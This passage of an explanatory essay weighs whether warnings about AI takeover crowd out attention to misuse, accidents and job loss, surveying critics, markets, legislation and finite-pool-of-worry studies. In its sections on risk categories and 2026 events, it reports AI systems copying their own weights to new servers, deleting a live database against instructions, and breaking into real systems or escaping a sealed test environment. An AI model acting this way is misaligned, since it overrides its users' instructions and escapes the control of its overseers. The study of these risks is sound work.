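# Does concern about AI takeover crowd out concern about misuse, accidents and economic disruption?

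## What kinds of AI risk are being compared, and what would crowding out mean?

People working on different harms from artificial intelligence (AI) compete for some of the same readers, grants, researchers and legislative time. Since about 2023, there has been a dispute over warnings from some researchers, company heads and politicians that AI systems could escape human control and even gain lasting power over humanity. Critics answer that these warnings draw attention and money away from harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) calls this the distraction argument. Whether the argument is right is partly a matter of evidence, but that evidence is hard to interpret without first establishing which risks are being compared and what it would take for one to crowd out another.

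### Four kinds of risk

Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm. For example, in November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts eight months of attempts to abuse the company's Claude models into seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

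An accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system that fails or that people rely on wrongly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) running a power grid. With no sign that a transmission line needs maintenance, the agent overloads it and causes a blackout, which can kill people.

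Economic disruption covers job loss, lower wages, inequality and financial instability caused by AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, cites Bank of Korea research on a possible case in South Korea. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not isolate AI's effect on these changes.

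Loss of control means that AI systems act against what people intend and people cannot correct or stop them. Takeover is the extreme case, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity. One example of loss of control would be a system that copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach and keeps running after the developer tries to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a laboratory study that showed the first of these steps, copying. Given the opportunity, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers.

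Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. People often use the word to mean loss of control, but the two are different. A misaligned chatbot that its developer can switch off is still under control. People could also lose control of a system that was not misaligned at the start. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be better. That would be both misuse and loss of control.

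The four kinds of risk overlap because misuse, accident and loss of control describe how a harm comes about, while economic disruption describes the harm itself. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the research organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to put a price on. Four ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure. The other four ended in war, a cybersecurity incident, mass manipulation and economic disruption. All 12 scenarios belong to one category if they are sorted by cause, but to seven if they are sorted by outcome.

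### Accident or loss of control?

Shah and colleagues sort AI risks mainly by who intends harm. In misuse the adversary is the user, in misalignment it is the AI system, and in a mistake there is no adversary. A fourth category covers harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. They warn that real cases will mix the categories. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights.

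Accidents and loss of control are the hardest categories to tell apart, since both start with an AI system doing something nobody wanted. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to make no changes. Stix and colleagues compare this case with two definitions of loss of control. It arguably fits the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not fit the one in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because regaining control was easy.

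The break-ins of 2026 divide opinion in the same way. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. People who focus on the misconfiguration see an accident, while those who focus on what the models then did may see a loss of control. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) supports the second reading. It defines loss of control as an agent taking an action outside what its operator authorised, where the action changes something in the outside world and no safeguard interrupts the change. Bengio and colleagues define it much more narrowly, as scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

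Even authors who agree on a definition of loss of control classify it differently. Bengio and colleagues list it under malfunctions, next to invented legal citations and buggy code. The World Internet Conference lists it under "catastrophic and existential risks" and cites the test break-ins there. The same news story can therefore count as attention to accidents in one tally and to catastrophe in another.

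### "Existential" and "future" are different labels

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, whatever its cause. Misuse of AI could therefore be an existential risk. For example, a small group could use AI to design a pathogen and then release it. This would be misuse, because the AI system would have done what its users told it to do.

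Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two routes to extinction in the literature. One is accidents and misuse, with weapons of mass destruction the main worry, and the other is AI systems whose goals clash with human interests. Misuse does not require a superhuman AI. They cite researchers who easily repurposed a drug-discovery AI system to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even a future, generally intelligent AI aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

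Conversely, loss of control can fall well short of existential catastrophe. Stix and colleagues reserve "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes on the scale of extinction. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. The least severe category, "deviation", covers losses under about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapt from a US government risk assessment.

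A newspaper search for "existential risk", run to test the distraction argument, will pick up stories about engineered pandemics as well as takeover. If the stories it finds did displace others, some of the stories responsible would be about misuse, which is one of the risks that critics say takeover talk pushes aside. Finer categories only partly solve this problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about 24 separate risks, but they acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under two of them.

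Critics more often contrast present harms with future ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers who use "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. These don't always go together. Today's systems, for instance, might have very long-lasting effects if unfair algorithms made inequality irreversible. Conflating the four can also lead people to rebut claims their opponents didn't make. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on it coming soon.

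Each of the four kinds of risk has a present form and a possible future form. The table's example of voice scams comes from the World Internet Conference, and its figure on writers' pay comes from Bengio and colleagues.

| Kind of risk | Already reported | Feared |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials | A small group engineers a pandemic |
| Accident | A coding agent deletes a live database | An AI agent blacks out a power grid |
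| Economic disruption | Writers' monthly earnings on one freelance platform fall 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release | AI does nearly all tasks better than people, and wages and employment fall |
| Loss of control | Models under test enter real organisations' systems (on the broader definitions only) | Takeover |

According to Swoboda and colleagues, the present harms that critics name most often include misinformation, privacy violations and algorithmic bias. Misinformation can be misuse or accident, and bias doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories. So a finding that talk of takeover did not reduce coverage of bias would not show that it did not reduce coverage of cyberattacks or lost jobs.

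### What could be crowded out

Crowding out happens when attention to one risk leaves another with less attention or fewer resources than it would otherwise have had. Attention and resources here cover at least four things, which researchers measure in different ways.

Crowding out could occur in individual worry, public and press attention, money and staff, or law-making. Psychologists have proposed a "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new worry displaces an old one. Researchers can test this with surveys and experiments. They can measure attention by counting articles or online searches, and track money and staff through grants and job records. For law-making, they can look at bills, statutes and the hours that legislators spend on them.

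Concern about takeover could crowd out other risks in public worry, news coverage, grants or legislation, and it could do so in one of these without the others. Someone may worry equally about takeover and unemployment while their newspaper has room for only one AI story a day. A foundation can shift its grants without newspaper readers noticing. A legislature with time for only one AI bill can address several risks in it, which is harder to do on a front page. If people in an experiment read about takeover and went on worrying about their jobs, that would be good evidence about worry, but it wouldn't show whether grants or legislation had shifted.

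The World Internet Conference concludes that trade-offs have to be made because governance resources and public attention are limited. But the amount that goes to AI is not fixed, so more concern about one AI risk need not mean less for another. Extra stories on takeover might replace stories on job loss, or they might replace stories on an unrelated subject such as football. A philanthropist who becomes alarmed about AI might move money out of global health and leave every other AI budget unchanged. Scarcity makes crowding out possible, but showing that it happened requires evidence that one AI risk gained attention or resources that another lost.

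### Share, volume and what would have happened anyway

Suppose a newspaper runs 10 stories about AI takeover and 90 about other AI risks in one year. A few years later, it runs 60 about takeover and 140 about other risks.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover stories | 10 | 60 |
| Stories on other AI risks | 90 | 140 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |
| Other risks' share | 90% | 70% |

Testing for crowding out means comparing the coverage the other risks received in the later year with what they would have received that year without the rise in takeover stories. A critic can truthfully report that their share of coverage fell from 90% to 70%, and a defender that the number of stories about them rose by more than half. Both are comparing the later year with the earlier one, so neither figure shows whether crowding out occurred.

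Suppose a newspaper covers AI takeover while its count of stories on other AI risks rises to 140. If it would otherwise have run 160 stories on those other risks, takeover coverage crowded out 20. If it would otherwise have run 120, takeover coverage added 20, perhaps by making editors curious about AI in general. If it would have run 140 anyway, takeover coverage made no difference. The same comparison applies when coverage of other risks shrinks. If the count fell from 90 to 80, but would otherwise have fallen to 70 because interest was fading, takeover coverage added 10.

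Researchers can't observe how much attention other AI risks would have received without concern about takeover, so they have to estimate it. To study worry, they can run an experiment, giving one randomly chosen group a text about takeover and another group something else. For newspapers, budgets and parliaments, they mostly have to rely on earlier trends and comparisons between similar places or topics. These methods are weaker because a common cause can affect everything at once. A striking new AI product might raise coverage of takeover, fraud and job loss in the same month, whether or not coverage of one was holding back coverage of another. Swoboda and colleagues apply this caution to the distraction argument. For each effect that critics allege, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

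The blurred borders between risk categories also affect these shares. Suppose 15 of the 60 takeover stories in the later year were about models breaking into companies during tests, and a second researcher counts those as accidents. That year now has 45 takeover stories and 155 on other risks, so the other risks' share is 77.5% instead of 70%, although the coverage is the same.

### Crowded out is not the same as neglected

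Even a perfect estimate would show only how much coverage was crowded out, not whether each risk got the attention it deserved. Suppose that takeover coverage crowded out 20 stories. If those stories would have repeated fraud warnings that readers already knew, and if takeover is both fairly likely and impossible to undo, the editors may have chosen well. Now suppose that it crowded out none. The 140 stories could still be far too few if some of the risks they cover are killing people and a little more pressure would get them fixed. Judging how much attention a risk deserves requires knowing how likely and how bad each risk is and what another hour or dollar would achieve, which a count of stories doesn't measure.

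## Who says takeover scenarios distract from other AI risks, and does the argument hold?

The complaint dates back to at least 2016, when Crawford and Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Doctors, lenders and employers relied on such systems, but there was no agreed way to assess their lasting effects on people. In one study, a machine-learning program that predicted complications from pneumonia wrongly advised doctors to send asthma patients home. The hospital sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the program's training records rarely marked them as needing further care. Meanwhile, public debate often focused on machines that might rule over people or destroy them. Crawford and Calo called such thought experiments valuable but insufficient, and wanted governments, foundations and companies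 to pay for far more research on deployed systems.

The debate became harsher in 2023. In May, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature*'s editors answered in June that people should stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. In an extract republished by the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, they argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine spurs countries to race for it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation, they said.

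In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* that year, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put more weight on the limits of attention and lawmaking. Governments pass only so many laws a year, they argue, academics can't consider every danger, and people take cues from one another about what to attend to. In their view, making extinction a global priority would therefore pull attention from authoritarian misuse and from AI's effects on workers, cybersecurity and privacy.

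A vice president at Google co-wrote the *Noema* article, but the best-known person in the industry to make the argument was Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs. In July 2023, a day after Meta opened access to its Llama 2 model, he said that many warnings about existential risk concerned models that didn't exist (The Independent, *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’*). In November, as the British government's AI safety summit opened at Bletchley Park, he said that speculative predictions must not crowd out "proximate challenges", such as the use of AI in the coming elections (Forrest 2023, *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*). The same week he compared fears of AI to a moral panic and warned against premature regulation (Hogg 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister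 compares AI fears*).

### The warnings of September 2026

The argument that takeover scenarios distract from other AI risks came back in force in 2026 because warnings about takeover did. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

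Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

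Little of this was new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher, had already put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. But Coxon's post reached a new audience. It passed 110 million views within about a day, and Fortune (2026) called it the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger safety measures and even a slowdown in developing new models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him.

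Critics responded within days. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Jacobin made the same complaint about distraction from existing harms in its headline, *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026).

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, believed that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and blamed journalists for not questioning them. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to a recent test in which an OpenAI model had escaped a sealed environment and got into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball complained that nobody asked Coxon whether he had any other evidence, or asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. Ball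 wanted laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse imagery, copyright violation and political deepfakes.

Ball also argued that news reports saying the OpenAI model had "gone rogue" drew attention away from the company, whose engineers had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Counting news stories would not reveal this problem, because a story can add to the coverage of AI accidents and still leave readers blaming the wrong party.

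By November, the complaint was also coming from people who were neither hostile to AI nor dismissive of takeover. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, said in an interview that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He wanted policies that would encourage companies to use AI to support workers instead of replacing them, and feared that panic about extinction would leave no room to discuss such policies.

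### Three arguments under one name

These critics don't all make the same argument, and evidence against one version may leave another untouched.

Mollick's version of the argument is that attention is finite. Supporting it requires evidence that other AI risks received less attention, money or legislative time than they would have without the talk of takeover. The motives of the people warning about takeover are irrelevant to it.

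Lennard and *Nature*'s editors say that companies gain when debate turns to future risks. Supporting that claim requires evidence that companies gained, such as through weaker rules or more investment, and that the warnings caused the gain. Knowing whether a warning was sincere wouldn't show whether it helped a company, since honest warnings can help and cynical ones can backfire. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who said that existential claims may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

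The remaining version of the argument is that takeover is too unlikely to deserve the time. Richards and colleagues combine it with the point about finite attention. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people using AI to hurt other people are the greater danger. Supporting this version requires evidence about how likely takeover is. Work on takeover is mostly wasted if this version is right, even where it takes nothing away from work on other risks, but some displacement might be worth accepting if it is wrong.

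### Do companies gain from the warnings?

The most detailed accusation against the companies came five months before Coxon's resignation, in Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. Cigarette makers in the 1950s responded to evidence against their product by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new method, shifting attention to threats that don't exist yet. In March 2023 some of them, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. European Union lawmakers were then negotiating the AI Act with documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes in mind. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and, seconds later, praised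 voluntary rules designed by AI companies. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

Those events are suggestive, but Kayser-Bril doesn't show that the warnings changed von der Leyen's mind. A politician who believed the warnings would ordinarily have a reason to want a stricter law. Kayser-Bril argues that they made present risks look small and the companies look like the only ones who could handle what they had built. That could have happened, but ordinary lobbying over cost and competitiveness could have influenced her too. The failure to observe the moratorium is also weak evidence of bad faith, because people who sincerely believed the warnings would behave the same way if they feared being overtaken, as Coxon described.

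Swoboda and colleagues looked for the causal claims in arguments like this one. They rebuilt the distraction argument from articles, blog posts and interviews, and gave it this form:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It leads technology executives to dominate public policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation. It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks. And it leads politicians to aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
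2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

This reconstruction of the argument requires all four effects, but a critic needs only one if it is large enough. The reconstruction also leaves out how likely takeover is, so it can't be used to test Franzen's version.

Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the moratorium letter that Kayser-Bril attacks. His employer is a reason to check the steps of the argument, as Clegg's was, but it doesn't make them wrong.

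Some critics say that talk of extinction hypes AI and attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk caused the funding, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. This is a good objection, but it shows only that the critics haven't proved their case.

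The slowdown call of 2026 was a rough test of whether talk of doom lifts AI shares. On the following Monday morning, Nvidia fell more than 3% and an index of chipmakers almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each rose by between 1% and 2% (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). One analyst reasoned that companies that buy chips could stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they had. The Nasdaq index fell 1% that day (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). These mixed results do not fit a simple claim that doom lifts AI shares, but investors were reacting more to a proposed slowdown than to talk of extinction, and oil prices and bond yields were also unsettling markets that morning. Anthropic, the company that critics most suspected of fear marketing, had no public share price because it was still weeks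 from its stock market listing.

**Executives and self-regulation.** Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside executives. They add that executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually while playing risks down. Kayser-Bril uses tobacco to argue that AI executives behave strangely, while Swoboda and colleagues use it to argue that these executives would have had influence anyway. Both can be right, but nobody has measured whether the warnings gave executives more influence than their money alone would have bought.

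Events in 2026 weaken the part of the argument about self-regulation. Axios described companies that "practically beg for regulation or a global pause", although critics told Axios that the companies wanted rules that would favour the dominant firms. The worry about who gets to speak holds up better. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best, even junior researchers.

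**Corporate framing.** Swoboda and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of companies steering debate toward future dangers. They noted that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased output from the company's image generator unacceptable, and OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. Their conclusion is harder to defend now, because by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all publicly warning of existential risk.

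Later events support another of their predictions, that such warnings would be a risky strategy for a company because they would probably make the public and politicians more worried about AI and bring more regulation. Two days after Coxon's resignation, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the AI labs were "in full panic" about public opinion and afraid that both US parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election. The warnings do not seem to have worked as a diversion, although they may still have been intended as one.

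**Legislation.** Two American examples disprove the claim that politicians attended only to future dangers from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as future dangers. These examples can't show that present harms got as much legislative time as they would have without concern about future ones. They are also now old, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing a ban on superintelligence and convening colleagues for a briefing on AI's dangers.

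The Bletchley summit covered more than takeover, though critics often cite it as the moment when politicians became preoccupied with that risk. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* says that pessimists about extinction dominated some of the discussions "but by no means all". Britain's deputy prime minister told the BBC that the first set of risks on the agenda was societal, including bias, disinformation and deepfakes.

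### From effects to distraction

Swoboda and colleagues argue that even if all four effects were real, they would not cause distraction, because attention need not be zero-sum and existential risk invites people to consider many routes to disaster. They rely on figures that Grunewald collected in 2023, in which search interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field held steady or grew.

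This is the weakest part of their case. Interest in all AI harms was likely to rise after ChatGPT, so crowding out could have occurred even if the figure held steady. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. For instance, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias from training data, but this might be ineffective against existential risk.

They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". That is fair to the causal claims about companies, which critics have mostly supported by pointing to timing and motive. It is less convincing as a reply to Mollick, whose argument doesn't depend on any claim about companies. Whatever executives intended, he is right if readers and legislators can pay attention to only one AI story at a time. Only measurements of public concern, news coverage, funding and legislation can settle whether they can.

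### Does a small chance of a vast harm earn the time?

The philosopher Huw Price challenged *Nature*'s editors directly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). He co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he too has a stake in the answer. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) develops his reply and states the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms apply this principle to chest pain, accepting a great many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse.

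Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights is a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. Someone who wants takeover studied therefore only has to show that it isn't extremely improbable, while someone who wants to set it aside has the harder task of showing that it is. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors had nothing like the expertise to show that.

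Richards and colleagues had already compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the worst imaginable outcome always takes priority. They wrote that people don't set priorities that way. An asteroid strike could end civilisation, yet governments spend little on preventing one because it is so improbable. Price accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny, but says that those claimed for AI are very far from tiny.

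So a lot depends on the estimate of the risk, and Ball objects that Hubinger's seems to come from nowhere. Price would say that this is normal for new technologies, where decision-makers have to work with rough and contested expert judgements. That seems right up to a point. A made-up 10% is poor evidence that the risk is 10%, but doubting the figure isn't enough reason to call the risk negligible. Franzen's claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would value humanity is no better grounded than Hubinger's estimate, and Hubinger thinks nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI would do so.

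Richards and colleagues also tried to infer the probability from behaviour. They argued that if AI researchers believed in the danger, they would want to stop all AI research, and most didn't. Events in 2026 weakened this argument, because Coxon did stop and two company heads asked for a slowdown. Those who kept working explained that a rival would carry on without them, which is consistent with believing in the danger.

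Some people who use Price's principle still want it to prove more than it does. It sets a threshold for taking a risk seriously but doesn't determine what share of the effort a risk above that threshold should get. It also applies equally to misuse, such as somebody engineering a pandemic with AI's help. Richards and colleagues grant that some research on extinction from AI is worthwhile and object only to ranking that risk alongside climate change and nuclear war, so they disagree with Price less than the two titles suggest.

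### Are worries about AI complements?

Price also answered *Nature* by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. Regulators have to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit people's choices later. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan in *Time* in August 2023, similarly argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Even Richards and colleagues acknowledge that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, and that methods for detecting manipulation by AI would be useful either way.

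Some of the reaction to Coxon fits this picture. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* responded to the extinction warnings by asking why private companies should have such power at all, given the many other catastrophic harms that AI risks causing. In a poll dated 9 September, 64% of respondents thought AI at least somewhat likely to endanger human survival one day, and 80% believed it would destroy a large number of jobs in the next five to ten years. Franzen, who reports the figures, notes that the polling firm is aligned with the Democrats and that critics have accused it of asking leading questions. The poll shows that worry about extinction and jobs can both be high at once, but not whether one raised the other. Experiments are better suited to testing that, and Hoes and Gilardi's found that headlines about existential risk did not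 reduce people's concern about immediate harms.

Concern about one AI risk can reinforce concern about another even when the policies for addressing them conflict. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which make sense to someone who fears an AI system spreading beyond human control but could make AI less transparent and help a few firms monopolise it. The reply that worries about AI are "usually" complements is therefore more persuasive about how people feel than about what governments should do, and nobody has counted how often it holds.

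### The opposite complaint

Some people who fear takeover make the same accusation in reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. He has complained that smaller present-day problems derailed work on preventing it. Others say that American politicians came to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias and stopped listening.

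This complaint should be tested in the same way as the original one. Attention to deepfakes could use up the time a legislature has for AI, but showing that it has requires a comparison with what legislators would otherwise have done. Companies can also gain from talk of present harms. Clegg played down existential warnings and wanted governments to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which would suit a firm that gives its models away for others to use. As with Kayser-Bril's executives, this shows only a motive. The claim that present harms are too small to deserve the time depends on how likely and how bad takeover is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

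The reverse complaint, that other AI risks distract from takeover, has one piece of evidence of a kind the original complaint lacks, which is a decision-maker who gave the other risks as a reason. When Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, he argued that its focus on the largest models overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might prove just as disruptive. He also said that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and hold back innovation. That second concern might have been enough for a veto on its own.

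## Does worry about one danger reduce worry about another?

Mollick's complaint depends on the assumption that people can feel only a limited amount of concern. Psychologists have studied that assumption since the 1990s, mostly by asking whether recessions, wars and disease make people worry less about climate change. Experiments on AI came much later, and there are still very few.

### Two rival predictions

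The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a finite pool of worry, in which a new worry displaces an old one, to explain why public concern about the environment rises and falls. The idea predicts a change within individuals. If Coxon's post alarmed someone about AI takeover, that person should then worry less about losing their job to AI than if they had not read it.

The rival hypothesis is that worry spreads, which psychologists call affect generalisation. It predicts that the same reader would come away more worried about their job as well. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, describe two ways this might happen. A severe shock may destroy a person's assumption that the world is safe and predictable, which makes every other threat look more real. Or, as the sociologist Ulrich Beck argued, living through one man-made danger may make people notice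 how many others modern societies produce. Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020), in *Credible Threat*, add a political route, in which someone who decides that one global threat needs a strong government response concludes the same about the next. (The lead author is Ann Bostrom, who studies how people perceive risk, and not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

If two worries are unrelated, a rise in one should leave the other unchanged. A finite pool of worry could produce the same result, because someone with few worries may have room for another. That makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since whenever a study finds no displacement, supporters can argue that people had room to spare. A fair test needs a new worry big enough to use up that room, and few have been bigger than COVID-19.

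### What COVID-19 did to worry about the climate

*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) uses two surveys about climate change. The first, in April 2019, covered 2,777 UK residents. The second, in June 2020, about three months into lockdown, put the same questions to 1,858 of them. Comparing the same people's answers means that a change in the average can't come from a change in who answered.

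Four of the questions asked how serious climate change was. The average didn't change detectably on three, and on the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", it fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Five more questions asked whether climate change was real and whether people were causing it, and on four of those opinion moved slightly towards yes. Evensen and colleagues also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world, 33% chose COVID-19 and 55% climate change.

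The topics people wrote about changed much more. In a collection of about 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year to February 2020 to 0.064% between March and August. People were probably writing less about the climate, because extra tweets about other subjects could explain the whole drop only if they had more than doubled the total number of tweets. The word "covid" appeared in only 1.5% of tweets.

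Attention to climate change on Twitter more than halved, while people's judgement of its seriousness hardly changed. The same could happen with AI, so we can't tell from counts of articles or online searches about job loss whether people have become less worried about it.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, someone may keep rating climate change as very serious while worrying about it less, and Evensen and colleagues themselves ask for measures closer to emotion. Second, the 14 months between the surveys included youth climate strikes, the Australian wildfires and Extinction Rebellion's protests, which could have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. The researchers doubt this because only about 3% of the sample had taken part in the strikes or had a family member who did, and having heard about such events didn't predict whose views changed.

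Their preferred explanation is that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Studies after the 2008 recession had found that economic trouble did displace concern about the climate, but people had since had another decade to make up their minds about it. If familiarity protects a worry from being displaced, the finding may not apply well to AI, because most people have been thinking about its risks for only a few years.

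Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, treated a finite pool of worry and a finite pool of attention as separate hypotheses. They tracked what people in the United States, Italy and China said they worried about and paid attention to, along with Twitter and news coverage. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Repeated surveys of a large sample of Americans showed the same pattern. In an early poster from the project, Sisco (2020) reported that attention to terrorism had also fallen, and summarized the result for worry as "worry begets worry". Weber, who proposed the finite pool of worry, co-authored the 2023 article and so helped to show that the evidence for that idea is limited and that a finite pool of attention fits the data better.

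### A war and a smoggy city

Two more recent studies point in opposite directions, and neither is as well designed as the British one.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from September and October 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale invasion. Respondents rated how much the outbreak of war had affected their lives, from 0 to 10, and how worried they were about personally experiencing bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years. Just over half rated the war's impact at 10, meaning "my life changed completely". Of these, 56% were highly worried about the weather, against 44% of those who rated the impact at 5 or below. After adjustment for age, sex, region and whether people lived in a town, the odds of high rather than low worry were 2.35 times as great in the most affected group as in the least affected. People who answered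 between 6 and 9 didn't differ reliably from the least affected.

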